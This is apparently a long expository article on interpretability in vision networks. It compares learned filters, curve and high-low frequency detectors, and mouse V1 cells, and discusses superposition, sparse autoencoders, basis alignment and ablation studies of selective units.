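The famous example is AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012. *Gabor Layers Enhance Network Robustness* (2019) describes AlexNet's first-layer filters as blobs and as oriented edges and bars of various sizes. In InceptionV1, a slightly later network from Google, 85% of first-layer filters detect either lines or contrasting colours, according to the newsletter Dynamically Typed.

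The remaining filters are harder to classify. *Emergence of Lie symmetries in functional architectures learned by CNNs* (2021) fitted Gabor functions to the first layer of a convolutional network and found that some filters had more complex shapes, neither Gabor-like nor round. *Patches Are All You Need?* (2022) found Gabor-like filters, coloured blobs and some filters that looked like noise in another design, ConvMixer.

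More recent convolutional networks have edge-like filters in all their layers. *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters* (2025) describes research on ConvNeXt, a design in which each spatial filter takes input from only one output of the previous layer. Researchers sorted millions of trained filters into a few classes that resemble Gaussians and their derivatives, shapes that also fit simple cells well. They could replace them all with eight filters without much loss of performance. In a deep layer, an edge-like filter detects changes in whatever its input measures. If the input measures how furry each part of the image is, the filter detects changes in furriness, so it isn't an edge detector in the usual sense.

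Vision transformers are a better test because their design is less like the visual cortex. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches, converts each patch into a list of numbers, and shares information among all the patches from the first layer onwards. *LeViT* (2021) found patterns similar to Gabor filters in the first layer of a transformer called DeiT. In an ordinary convolutional network, filters tend to become smooth because their successive positions overlap, which gives neighbouring weights similar corrections. DeiT's patches don't overlap, so its filters must be smooth for some other reason. But each patch is still a small local region, so the design keeps some of the locality of a convolutional network.

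The most systematic recent evidence comes from Mohan, Naganoor and colleagues (2026), in *IRIS*. They showed vision transformers 720 striped patterns, covering 36 orientations, five spatial frequencies and four phases. One of their measures was whether patterns with similar orientations produced similar activity in a layer as a whole. In most of the transformers this measure rose in the early layers and then fell, but how long it stayed high depended strongly on the training task:

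| Model | Training task | Where the orientation code is strong |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 and DINOv3 | Match its own outputs for different views of an image | Up to about 60% of the way through |
| AIMv2 | Predict the next part of the input | Collapses by about 10% |
| MAE | Fill in hidden patches | Still rising at the last layer |

Mohan and colleagues also measured how sharply individual elements were tuned. Turning the stripes 15 to 40 degrees from an element's preferred orientation typically halved its response above baseline, making the tuning about as sharp as in V1. In one transformer they followed through training, the early and middle layers gained orientation-selective units, while the deepest layers lost them.

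These measurements show that the transformers have orientation tuning, but not that they contain simple cells. Mohan and colleagues averaged each response over positions and combined it across phases, which removes the difference between simple and complex cells. Their main measurements of individual elements also used learned directions in activation space, not single units.

Their selectivity index can also overstate how much a unit's response depends on orientation, because the method first subtracts the unit's lowest response. For example, a unit that responds to stripes at 0, 45, 90 and 135 degrees with values of 4, 2, 0 and 2 has an index of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. A unit with responses of 104, 102, 100 and 102 has the same index. The number of selective units therefore includes some whose output may hardly depend on orientation.

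### An inventory of InceptionV1

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI (2020) looked beyond the first layer. In *Zoom In*, they proposed studying networks much as biologists study cells, by examining individual units and the weights between them. They made three deliberately speculative claims: networks consist of understandable features, weights connect these features into understandable "circuits", and similar features and circuits form in different networks (universality). He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) list all three as the main assumptions of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal parts produce its behaviour.

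The group sorted the 1,056 units in InceptionV1's first five layers into families. (In a convolutional network, researchers usually count all the copies of one filter as a single unit.)

| Layer | Examples of units |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gabor filters, colour contrast |
| 2 | Edges in roughly one place, whichever side is darker |
| 3 | Lines, tiny curves, corners |
| 4 | Curves, small circles, triangles |
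| 5 | Larger curves, object boundaries, crude small heads |

The second layer closely resembles Hubel and Wiesel's proposal for complex cells. Gabor filters in the first layer tend to come in pairs, one the negative of the other, so that one responds to an edge with light on the left and the other to an edge with light on the right. A second-layer unit that both filters excite responds to either edge.

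The inventory is useful, but its families are human groupings, some of which the researchers called categories of convenience. They studied some units for months and others for a few minutes. Many units in the fifth layer fit no simple description.

### Testing a curve detector

The group chose the fifth layer's curve detectors for its most thorough tests. These units respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, and different units prefer curves facing different ways. Olah and colleagues give seven arguments that the units really detect curves. Four resemble experiments on cells:

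- A program that searches for an image to excite one of these units produces curves.
- The photographs that excite the unit most contain curves at the expected angle.
- The unit responds to computer-drawn curves near that angle, but not strongly to straight lines or sharp corners.
- If a photograph that excites the unit is rotated, the unit gradually stops responding and the unit for the next angle takes over.

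The other three arguments are based on the weights, which physiologists can rarely measure in a brain. First, the incoming weights form a recognisable procedure for finding curves. Second, later units that receive strong input from the curve detectors respond to things that contain curves, such as circles and spirals. Third, the group could replace the learned weights with weights it had written itself.

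In a closer study of one curve unit, a researcher sorted more than 800 images by hand and found that the unit's strongest responses were almost all to curves. But strong responses are rare, and clear and imperfect curves together accounted for 55% of the unit's total output. The group attributed much of the rest to noise and to curves the researcher had missed. This is plausible, since closer analysis revealed subtle curves in many of the other images, but the curve label is still much more secure for strong responses than for weak ones. Tiny changes to a drawn curve could also change the response by several standard deviations.

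The handwritten replacement is the most demanding of the seven tests, because a wrong account of the procedure would probably not reproduce the unit's behaviour. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) built a small network and set its weights by hand instead of training it. Its curve units responded to drawn curves approximately as InceptionV1's did across a range of radii and angles, which shows that the procedure is enough to produce curve detection. Measuring how much InceptionV1 relies on its curve units to classify photographs requires experiments that remove them.

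### How edges become curves

A curve is a series of short edges whose angle changes steadily, so a unit can detect one by looking for the right edge at each point. Suppose the previous layer has units for rising, flat and falling edges at three neighbouring places, and each outputs 1 when its edge is present. A unit for a gentle arch could use these weights, with a bias of −3 and a ReLU:

| Edge | Left | Middle | Right |
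|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Flat | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Falling | −2 | 0 | 2 |

An arch has a rising edge on the left, a flat one in the middle and a falling one on the right, which gives 2 + 2 + 2 − 3 = 3. A flat line gives 2 − 3 = −1, so the unit is silent. An upside-down arch gives −2 + 2 − 2 − 3 = −5, so the unit is also silent but far more inhibited. Half an arch gives 2 + 2 − 3 = 1, as does a corner made of the rising and falling edges with nothing between them.

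InceptionV1 does something similar in more steps. Its third layer builds tiny curves from Gabor-like edges, and its fourth layer contains early curve detectors. Olah and colleagues examined the 5×5 grid of weights connecting an early curve detector to a fifth-layer one with the same orientation. The positive weights form a curve, so the later unit responds to a small matching piece of curve at each point along a larger one. Early detectors for the opposite orientation inhibit it. Fifth-layer units that respond most to curves at other angles have the same pattern of weights, rotated to match.

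Hubel and Wiesel had to infer this kind of hierarchy from the responses of cells. Researchers can read the connections in an artificial network directly, although Olah and colleagues acknowledge that the curve units also have many smaller weights whose role they don't understand.

### From networks to mouse cortex

Curve detectors were unsurprising, because physiologists already knew of cells that respond to curves, but the group also found detectors it hadn't expected. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes fifteen units in InceptionV1's fourth layer that respond to fine detail on one side of their receptive field and coarse or smooth patterns on the other. A sharp hummingbird against a blurred background is a good stimulus.

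The previous layer has one group of units for fine patterns and another for coarse ones. Each detector weights their inputs so that fine patterns excite it on one side and inhibit it on the other, while coarse patterns do the reverse. The network seems to use the detectors mainly to find object boundaries. Of the 20 units in the next layer with the strongest connections to them, eight help to detect boundaries.

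Similar units exist in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, always between 29% and 33% of the way through the layers. This is better evidence for universality than the existence of Gabor filters, because researchers weren't looking for a feature already known from the brain when they found these units.

*Zoom In* also suggested that features in artificial networks might predict ones that biologists had not yet found. It said a successful prediction would be "extremely strong evidence" for universality, and that some neuroscientists had named high-low frequency detectors as a candidate. Six years later, *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (Ding, Tran and colleagues, 2026) reported the two-part mouse cells described in the previous section.

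Ding and colleagues recorded V1 cells while awake mice looked at 5,100 photographs, then trained a convolutional network to predict the cells' responses. For each cell, they used the network to create 20 images that differed from one another as much as possible but were each predicted to produce at least 85% of the response to the cell's best image. When they showed such images to the mice, the cells' responses averaged about 75% of the response to the best image.

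The differences between a cell's 20 images revealed the two parts. New images combining a fixed pattern with different pieces of one texture produced 86% of the response to the original 20, while images with a shifting texture throughout produced 31%. In about 77% of the cells, the part with the shifting texture preferred finer detail than the fixed part did.

This makes the two-part structure fairly convincing, and the structure resembles the artificial detectors closely enough to count in favour of universality. But Ding and colleagues didn't set out to test that prediction. They draw the parallel with artificial networks in their discussion and don't measure how close it is. The match is probably partial, because the mouse cells need a particular pattern in one part, while the artificial units seem to accept coarse patterns fairly generally.

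The evidence that the cells detect boundaries is weaker, because it comes from the model's predictions. Ding and colleagues filled the objects and backgrounds of photographs with stripes and used the model to predict which image each cell would prefer most. For 99.1% of the cells, that image contained a boundary. A difference in spatial frequency alone defined the boundary in 39.2% of cases, and a difference in orientation alone in 21.6%.

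Using a convolutional network to study the cells could also make them look more like units in such networks. Other model designs gave similar images, and electrode recordings gave similar measures of the two-part structure, so this effect is unlikely to explain the whole result. The cells come from mice, and Ding and colleagues say the same comparison in primates would be important.

### What does convergence prove?

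Brains and several kinds of network may arrive at the same filters because they all analyse small regions of images that have the same statistics. This would explain the similarity without assuming that these filters are simply the right way to see. Sparse coding and independent component analysis produce edge filters from natural images without learning to recognise anything, so we can infer little about how AlexNet recognises objects from the fact that it has similar filters.

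Networks may not need photographs to form edge detectors. In *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds* (2026), transformers trained on simulations of visual experience before birth developed early layers sensitive to oriented edges. This fits the finding that some animals have orientation-selective cells by the time their eyes open. The result suggests that quite different inputs can produce a similar first stage, so that stage is weak evidence for any one explanation of how it forms.

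Researchers can separate the effects of learning from those of architecture by comparing trained networks with untrained ones, but the results so far conflict. *The Platonic Defense* (2026) found that trained encoders, networks that turn an input into a list of numbers, were 30 to 100 times more alike than untrained ones. In language models, *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that average similarity fell from 0.864 before training to 0.612 after it. The studies used different networks, but the choice of similarity measure may matter as much. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) cites recent work showing that apparent convergence between networks depends crucially on that choice.

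Studies agree more on how similarity between networks changes with depth. *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (2025) found that vision networks share the most concepts in their early layers and gradually fewer in later ones, with a slight rise near the output. *Discovering Hidden Visual Concepts Beyond Linguistic Input in Infant Learning* (2025) compared a model trained on infants' experience with standard image networks and found that the early layers were similar and the deeper ones diverged.

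Different networks can still learn a similar order of processing. *From Colors to Classes* (2025) found that vision transformers, like convolutional networks, go from colours and textures in early layers to objects in later ones, though their design doesn't force them to. But two networks can both have object-related units in their last layers without having the same ones. *Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations* (2026) compared models' processing steps directly. According to the summary in *The Platonic Defense*, layers at similar depths tended to be the most alike, but classifiers discarded low-level image statistics more strongly in later layers than other models did.

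Even a perfect similarity score wouldn't show that two networks have the same units. Take the vertical-line and horizontal-line units from the first section, whose outputs are (5, 0) for a vertical line, (0, 5) for a horizontal line and (3, 3) for a cross. Suppose a second network has units for the sum and the difference of these outputs, each divided by √2. Its outputs for the same images are about (3.5, 3.5), (3.5, −3.5) and (4.2, 0). The distances between the three images' outputs are exactly the same in both networks, so a similarity measure based on those distances gives a perfect score. But the second network's first unit has the same output for a vertical line as for a horizontal one, so it doesn't detect either.

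This also limits many comparisons with brains. *Is early vision like a convolutional neural net?*, a post on the neuroscience blog xcorr, points out that Brain-Score, which ranks networks by how well they predict recordings from the visual system, uses a measure that ignores such rotations. A high score therefore shows that a network contains the information needed to predict the cells' responses, but its individual units may not resemble those cells.

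Separately trained networks seem to share some individual features, and also some subspaces that they divide along different axes, according to early work described in *Contravariance Theory* (2026). For example, *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) found curve detectors in the second layer of a vision transformer, each tuned to one angle and together covering all angles. But these detectors were directions found by a sparse autoencoder, which applies sparse coding to a layer's activity. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) used the same method to find curve detectors that fill gaps among those the OpenAI group had found in that network by examining single units.

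## Do features line up with single units?

As the first section explained, single units aren't special in a network that computes only weighted sums. This holds for any rotation of a layer's activities, not just for sums and differences. Suppose the next layer multiplies the list of activities, z, by a table of weights, W. If we rotate the activities by Q and multiply the weights by Qᵀ, which undoes the rotation, the next layer receives WQᵀQz, which equals Wz.

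For example, if two units have activities of 3 and 1, and the next layer weights them by 2 and −1, the weighted sum is 5. Rotating the activities by 45 degrees turns them into (3 − 1)/√2 ≈ 1.41 and (3 + 1)/√2 ≈ 2.83. The same rotation turns the weights into about 2.12 and 0.71, and the weighted sum is still 5.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) note in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that the vectors some language models use to represent words are stable only up to a rotation, so individual entries are unlikely to mean anything.

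A ReLU removes this freedom. It turns activities of 3 and −1 into 3 and 0. If we rotate the original activities first, they become 2.83 and 1.41. Both are positive, so the ReLU leaves them unchanged, and rotating back gives 3 and −1. The unit axes are therefore special, but that alone doesn't explain why features would lie along them.

### Why mixing can cost more

Whittington and Dorrell argue that the reason is energy. The example in the first section compared total firing, but their proof uses mean squared activity. A simple case has two independent factors, e₁ and e₂, each uniform between −1 and 1, and two units whose activity can't be negative. The mean square of a quantity is its variance plus the square of its mean, and each factor has mean 0 and variance 1/3.

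1. With one factor per unit, each unit has to add 1 to its factor to avoid negative activity. Its mean square is 1/3 + 1² = 4/3, so the two units cost 8/3.
2. After a 45-degree rotation, the units carry (e₁ − e₂)/√2 and (e₁ + e₂)/√2. Each mixture still has a variance of 1/3, but its lowest value is −√2, so the unit has to add √2. Its mean square is 1/3 + 2 = 7/3, and the two units cost 14/3.

The rotated code uses 75% more energy to carry the same information. The difference comes entirely from the added constants, which are larger for mixed units because both factors can be extreme at once. In *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022) prove more generally that if the factors are independent and the units' total variance is fixed, the linear codes that use the least energy give each unit at most one factor.

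The advantage reverses if the factors are never extreme together. Suppose they are spread evenly over the diamond |e₁| + |e₂| ≤ 1 instead of the square. Each factor still ranges from −1 to 1, but when one is at its limit, the other must be 0. The variance is now 1/6 for both the factors and the mixtures, but a mixture never falls below −1/√2.

| Factors fill | One factor per unit | Rotated by 45 degrees |
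|---|---|---|
| Square | 2 × (1/3 + 1) = 8/3 | 2 × (1/3 + 2) = 14/3 |
| Diamond | 2 × (1/6 + 1) = 7/3 | 2 × (1/6 + 1/2) = 4/3 |

Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024) worked out exactly when a separate unit for each factor is most efficient, in *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*. For two uncorrelated factors that range from −1 to 1, the smallest convex shape that contains the data must also contain a circle of radius 1 around the centre. Data that fill a square meet this condition, but data that fill a diamond don't, because the diamond's sides come within 0.71 of the centre. If we trim the square's four corners equally, separate units remain the most efficient until the square has become a regular octagon. The factors therefore don't have to be independent, but their extreme combinations matter a great deal. In one of the paper's datasets,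 removing a single point changed the best code from separate to mixed.

These proofs assume that each unit's activity is a linear function of the factors. In a corrected version of their paper, Whittington and colleagues show that the result fails without this assumption. Their counterexample uses pairs of units, one for the positive part of a quantity and one for the negative part, so neither needs an added constant. Four such units representing the two mixtures have a total activity energy of 2/3, half that of the best linear code with readout weights of the same overall size.

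The squared activity is also 2/3 when separate pairs carry e₁ and e₂, because a rotation doesn't change the sum of squares, so it gives no reason to prefer either code. This weakens the argument especially for early vision, since the Gabor filters in InceptionV1's first layer tend to come in opposite pairs of this kind.

Sparse factors can restore the advantage if we count total activity instead of squared activity. In the sparse-coding example, the two rare causes are each present in 10% of images. A pair of units that carries them separately has an average total activity of 0.20, compared with 0.27 for a pair that carries the mixtures.

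### Training networks under these constraints

Whittington and colleagues tested the theory by training small networks on data that mixed six independent factors. They kept activity non-negative and penalised large activities and large weights. The networks developed a separate group of units for each factor, but removing any one of these three constraints made the units mix the factors. When a deeper network was given a nonlinear distortion of the data, only its later layers separated the factors.

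Dorrell and colleagues then varied how the factors occurred together. In one task, each image had a single bright pixel, and the network had to output which of nine regions the pixel was in and which of nine positions it occupied there. When all combinations were equally common, the hidden units separated region from position. Removing corner combinations, such as the first region with the first position, made the units increasingly mixed. Removing the combinations along the diagonal did not have this effect, although it was in some ways a more drastic change.

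These experiments support the theory for networks whose designers know the factors and impose the constraints. Ordinary image networks often have ReLUs and a penalty on large weights, but less often a penalty on activity. Nobody has a list of the factors behind natural photographs, so we can't check whether they fill something like a square. The theory makes some alignment in ordinary networks plausible but doesn't predict how much.

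When features line up with single units, they can reveal how a network solves a problem. Whittington and Dorrell discuss a task with four inputs, each made of three numbers. The first two numbers give the answer only in combination, while the third gives it directly but has a small magnitude, Δ. A network can use two hidden units that read the third number, or four units that each respond to one input. The smallest possible weight penalty is 4/Δ for the two-unit solution and 8/√(2 + Δ²) for the four-unit solution. These are 8 and 5.3 if Δ is 0.5, and 4 and 4.6 if Δ is 1, so the penalty favours four units in the first case and two in the second. A researcher could tell which solution the network used by looking at its units.

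### Random directions and labelled concepts

In the first well-known test on ordinary networks, Szegedy and colleagues found the held-out images that most strongly activated each unit in networks trained on handwritten digits and photographs. They did the same for random directions in activation space. The images for a given unit or direction had something in common, such as a rounded stroke at the top of a digit. The researchers concluded that units were no better than random directions for inspecting what a layer represents.

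Four years later, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) reached the opposite conclusion in *Network Dissection*. They used a collection of images in which people had labelled the pixels that belonged to each of 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, objects and parts of objects. Their method had four steps:

1. For each unit, find the activity level that it exceeds at only 0.5% of image positions.
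2. Mark the regions of each image where the unit exceeds that level.
3. Divide the area that the marked regions share with a concept's labelled regions by the total area that either covers.
4. Call the unit a detector for its best-matching concept if this score is above 0.04.

Bau and colleagues applied this to the 256 units in AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer, then to 256 directions produced by a random rotation of the layer. The rotated directions matched 80% fewer distinct concepts. Smaller rotations caused smaller drops. A longer version of the study, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), found a significant drop in both networks it tested. The rotation discards no information, since the next layer could undo it, so the drop in matched concepts must come from the choice of axes.

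The two results are compatible because one is based on the few top images and the other on the top 0.5% of all positions. Suppose dogs produce activities of (5, 0) in two units and cats produce (0, 5). Along the direction (0.8, 0.6), dogs score 4 and cats score 3. The top images are all dogs, so a person who sees only those would call it a dog direction, even though it also responds to cats. Similar images tend to produce similar activities, so the few top images along almost any direction will probably look alike. The top 0.5% is a much larger set, and along a random direction it will probably include pieces of several concepts without matching any of them well.

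The 80% figure also needs care because Bau and colleagues counted each concept once, so the count would fall even if many rotated directions matched the same concept. Their threshold for a match is also low. If a unit marks 100 pixels and the concept covers 100, an overlap of eight pixels is enough. They report that other thresholds changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks, so the threshold probably isn't responsible for the drop. The experiment is good evidence that units match concepts better than random directions do, but it leaves open whether carefully chosen directions would do better still.

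### Directions that are clearer than units

Klindt and colleagues looked for such directions in an early layer of ResNet50, a convolutional network. They clustered images by the activity each one produced, and used the direction from zero to the centre of each cluster. They then scored each direction by how similar its five top images were, using a measure that agreed moderately well with human judgements. The cluster directions scored higher than the individual units.

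They also added the activities of every pair of units. Most sums were less interpretable than the more interpretable unit in the pair, which fits Bau and colleagues' finding that the axes aren't arbitrary. But a sizeable minority were more interpretable, and the units that were clearest on their own gained least from pairing.

However, Klindt and colleagues found the same advantage for clusters in untrained networks, so part of the improvement must come from the images and the network's layout rather than from learned features. Clustering by activity also tends to group similar images together, which raises the score.

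Human judgements are better evidence. In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) tested 481 people on ResNet50 and an older network, VGG16. Each person saw nine images that strongly activated a unit or direction and nine that didn't, then chose which of two new images belonged with the first group, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. In the second and third tests, the researchers tried to show the same kinds of things in both groups of images, so that people couldn't succeed by noticing, for example, that one group contained no monkeys.

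| Test | Single units | Directions |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet50, subjects matched | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16, subjects matched | 77.1% | 81.5% |

People consistently scored higher with the directions than with single units, by about 4 to 9 percentage points, but they did far better than chance with both. The gap was wider in deeper layers because scores for directions rose with depth, while scores for units stayed roughly level.

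Colin and colleagues also measured how close the directions were to single units, on a scale where 1 means a direction is one unit and 0 means it is spread evenly over all of them. The average was 0.40 for ResNet50 and 0.45 for VGG16. In a layer of 256 units, a direction spread evenly over 100 of them would score 0.40, so on average these directions weren't close to single units.

For each unit, Colin and colleagues took the 300 images that activated it most, found ten directions that together approximated the layer's activity on those images, and tested one of the ten. This shows that the images that strongly activate a unit often contain a clearer pattern than the one the unit itself detects. The comparison doesn't cover whole layers, and the researchers leave it to future work to test directions that describe all of a layer's activity.

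### More features than units

One explanation for these results is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units by giving them overlapping directions. Suppose a layer has four units and has to represent six features, each of which activates a different pair of units:

| Feature | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Car front | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
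| Lamp | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Arch | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Wheel | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Keyboard | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A unit in the next layer can detect cats by computing A + B − 1 and applying a ReLU. A cat gives 1. A car front gives 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, and a keyboard gives −1, which the ReLU turns into 0. Similar units can detect the other five features.

The nonlinearity is necessary. A cat and a keyboard together give every unit an activity of 1, and so do a car front and a wheel. A weighted sum that gave 1 for a cat and 0 for everything else would have to equal 1 for the first pair and 0 for the second, which is impossible because the activities are identical.

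The layer's activations are the same for these combinations, so all six detectors fire when a cat and a keyboard appear together. This matters less when features are rare. If each appears independently in 1% of images, only about 0.15% of images contain two or more, compared with 58% if each appears in 30%. Superposition is therefore useful mainly for sparse features, but the potential gain is large, since 100 units have 4,950 different pairs.

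All four units in this example are polysemantic. Unit A responds to cats, car fronts and lamps, and a researcher who studied it alone would find no common theme. *Making Sense Of Distributed Representations With Activation Spectroscopy* (2025) cites similar units in real networks, which respond to both cats and the fronts of cars. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016), a program searching for one unit's ideal input repeatedly produced a hybrid of a yellow dog and a bathtub.

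In language models, a single unit can respond to even more varied features. In 2023 Trenton Bricken and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic described a unit in a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

Polysemantic units don't prove that a network uses superposition. In the diamond example, both units of the more efficient code respond to both factors, yet the code stores only two factors in two units. Mixed selectivity in cells has other possible explanations, such as its usefulness for flexible readouts.

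### Sparse autoencoders

If superposition is common, researchers need a way to find the directions. Searching through every possible group of units is hopeless, since even 20 units form more than a million groups. A sparse autoencoder instead learns a long list of directions from examples of a layer's activity, x. It computes

f = ReLU(Ex + b)

x̂ = Df + c

where E and D are tables of weights, b and c are lists of constants, and f usually has many more elements than the layer has units. Each column of D is a direction in activation space, and each element of f measures how much of that direction the activity contains. Training minimises

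|x − x̂|² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) traces the method to Olshausen and Field's sparse coding, where the two terms serve the same purposes. The main differences are that the input is a network's activity instead of an image, and that one weighted sum followed by a ReLU replaces the search for the best coefficients.

In the six-feature example, a cat activates units A and B at 1 each. Describing this activation along the original axes takes two coefficients of 1, for a penalty of 2λ. A direction of length 1 halfway between the two axes needs only one coefficient, √2, so the penalty falls to 1.41λ. An autoencoder with six elements can therefore reduce its loss by learning one direction for each feature.

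Bricken and colleagues used this method to divide a layer of 512 units into more than 4,000 features. One of the researchers rated 162 units and learned directions and found the directions substantially more interpretable, according to Colin and colleagues. This is weak evidence because it comes from a single rater on the research team. The later experiments with 481 people support the same conclusion for vision, although they used a different method to find directions.

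Researchers who use sparse autoencoders keep the idea of a feature detector but stop looking for detectors among the network's own units. Each element of f is an artificial neuron with a ReLU. Researchers usually collect the inputs that activate it most and name it, much as physiologists did with cells. But they have trained these new neurons to be active rarely, so Lindsay's point about engineered resemblances applies. If the autoencoder's elements look like feature detectors, that is weaker evidence about the network than the same resemblance in its own units would be.

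### Is there one right set of directions?

The penalty used to recover features from superposition can also produce features that the network doesn't have. Anthropic's note on distributed representations distinguishes superposition from composition, in which independent features combine to describe an object. It illustrates the difference with codes for coloured shapes, borrowed from the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe.

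Suppose a layer has three units for colours and three for shapes. A red triangle activates two units, for a penalty of 2λ. An autoencoder with an element for each of the nine combinations needs only one coefficient of √2, for a penalty of 1.41λ. This is the same arithmetic as for the cat. An autoencoder with enough elements can therefore learn nine "features" in a layer that has six. In the extreme case, it could learn one element for every training example, which would reconstruct the data perfectly but give no insight into the layer.

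*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, a 2025 paper by Patrick Leask and colleagues, gives evidence that autoencoders miss some features and learn others that can be divided. The researchers moved elements from larger autoencoders into smaller ones trained on the same activity. Some of these elements improved the reconstruction, so the smaller autoencoders had missed information. The researchers also trained a second autoencoder on the directions that the first had learned, and many of those directions split into parts. A direction for Einstein, for example, split into directions for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

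A larger autoencoder therefore finds things a smaller one misses, but its elements aren't necessarily more basic. This is a problem if the aim is to find the network's true features. It is less of a problem if the aim is a useful description, since descriptions at different levels of detail can both be accurate.

There might not be a single right set of features, even in principle, because a description that makes one part of a network easy to understand can make another part messy. Suppose a network represents a thousand animals using fifty attributes, such as size and furriness. One later unit might use only size, while another might respond only to cats. If we describe the network in terms of attributes, the size unit has one connection and the cat unit has up to fifty. The cat unit becomes simple if we use animals instead, but the size unit then depends on all thousand.

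Black and colleagues raise a different problem, that a direction's effect may not be proportional to its strength. In a linear network, doubling the activity along a direction doubles its effect on every later layer. In a network with ReLUs, it can also switch later units on or off. If a later unit computes ReLU(x − 2), strengths of 1, 3 and 6 produce outputs of 0, 1 and 4. A strength of 1 leaves the unit off, and doubling the strength from 3 to 6 quadruples the output.

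Their alternative is to study polytopes, the regions of activation space within which the same later units are switched on. The network is linear inside each polytope. This describes the computation exactly, but two later units can create four regions, and a hundred could in principle create 2¹⁰⁰. Researchers would have to group the regions before a person could understand them, which again raises the question of which groups are natural.

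### The strong feature hypothesis

The weak form of the feature hypothesis is that networks represent many things as directions, and the evidence for it is good. The strong form is that a network's whole computation consists of operations on such directions, and that each direction has a meaning a person can understand on its own. If the strong form were true, a complete catalogue of features would fully explain the network.

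The strong form requires every feature to be a single direction, but some apparently aren't. In 2024 Joshua Engels and colleagues found that language models represent the days of the week as points around a circle, which takes two dimensions. Seven separate directions, one for each day, would leave out the order of the days, such as Monday following Sunday, which the model needs to work out dates.

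Other directions could be real but not represent anything in the input. A computer program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, and the counter's value doesn't correspond to anything in the data. A network could have similar internal quantities. Someone who looked only at the inputs that activate such a direction might call it uninterpretable, even though its role would be obvious to anyone who understood the network's procedure.

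It is also unclear what counts as one meaning. If a network has a direction for dogs and others for greyhounds and poodles, "dog" could be one feature or a combination of many, and facts about the animals don't settle which. Naming a direction may also leave unexplained how the network computes it. If a direction is active for Arabic text, we know that the network distinguishes Arabic, but it could do this using the alphabet or grammar.

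The most basic objection is that a system can behave as if it knows something without storing it anywhere in particular. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called such knowledge tacit. For instance, the chess program AlphaZero chooses moves partly by searching through possible continuations. If a choice depends on thousands of positions, there may be no single internal quantity that represents the reason for it. Most networks don't run an explicit search, so this example doesn't show that tacit knowledge is common in them, only that it is possible.

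The weak form is enough for finding a particular feature, such as a direction for curves at one angle. But a researcher would need something close to the strong form to conclude that a network doesn't represent something because it's missing from a catalogue of directions.

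## Does what a unit responds to show what it does?

Researchers usually name a unit after its input. If the images that activate it show curves or dogs, they call it a curve detector or a dog detector. But what the unit does for the network also depends on how later layers use its output. A small network from 1988 showed that a unit's function can be very different from what its input suggests.

### Edge-like units that measure curvature

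In *Network model of shape-from-shading*, Lehky and Sejnowski (1988) used backpropagation to train a network to estimate a surface's curvature from its shading. The images showed smooth dome- and bowl-shaped surfaces lit from various directions. Input units with round centre-surround receptive fields, like those in the retina, fed 27 hidden units. These fed 24 output units, which represented the surface's orientation and how sharply it curved.

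After training, many of the hidden units had oriented receptive fields with excitatory and inhibitory strips, much like simple cells. The network used these units to calculate curvature, and its task didn't involve finding lines or edges. But a physiologist who mapped the fields with spots and bars would probably have called the units line or edge detectors.

The 3×3 model of a simple cell, with column weights of −1, 2 and −1, shows how this can happen. Suppose the image is part of a vertical cylinder lit from the front, so that it is brightest in the middle:

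| Surface | Brightness of the three columns | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | 1, 1, 1 | 0 |
| Gently curved | 0.8, 1, 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Sharply curved | 0.5, 1, 0.5 | 3 |

The response rises with curvature, although none of these images contains a line. The same unit gives 6 for a bright vertical line on a dark background. Its weights don't show whether the unit detects lines or measures curvature, because that depends on how the next layer uses its output.

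Lehky and Sejnowski called the pattern of a unit's outgoing connections its "projective field", and concluded that a unit's function depends on both its projective field and its receptive field. In their network, the outgoing connections showed that some hidden units helped mainly to compute the surface's orientation, while others helped to distinguish domes from bowls.

A network this small, trained on such simple surfaces, is poor evidence that real simple cells measure shading. But one counterexample is enough to show that an edge-like receptive field doesn't imply an edge-detecting function. In an artificial network, researchers can investigate a unit's function by examining its outgoing weights, or by deleting the unit and seeing what changes.

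### Deleting selective units

If selective units do most of a network's work, deleting them should do the most damage. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this on three networks:

- a fully connected network with two hidden layers, trained on handwritten digits;
- an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes;
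- a 50-layer convolutional network trained on ImageNet, which has photographs in a thousand classes.

They deleted a unit by fixing its output at zero, then measured how much the network's error on test images rose. To measure selectivity, they calculated (*m* − *r*)/(*m* + *r*), where *m* is the unit's average output for the class it responds to most strongly and *r* is its average output for all the other classes. A unit that averages 6 for cats and 2 for everything else scores 0.5, and a unit that responds only to cats scores 1.

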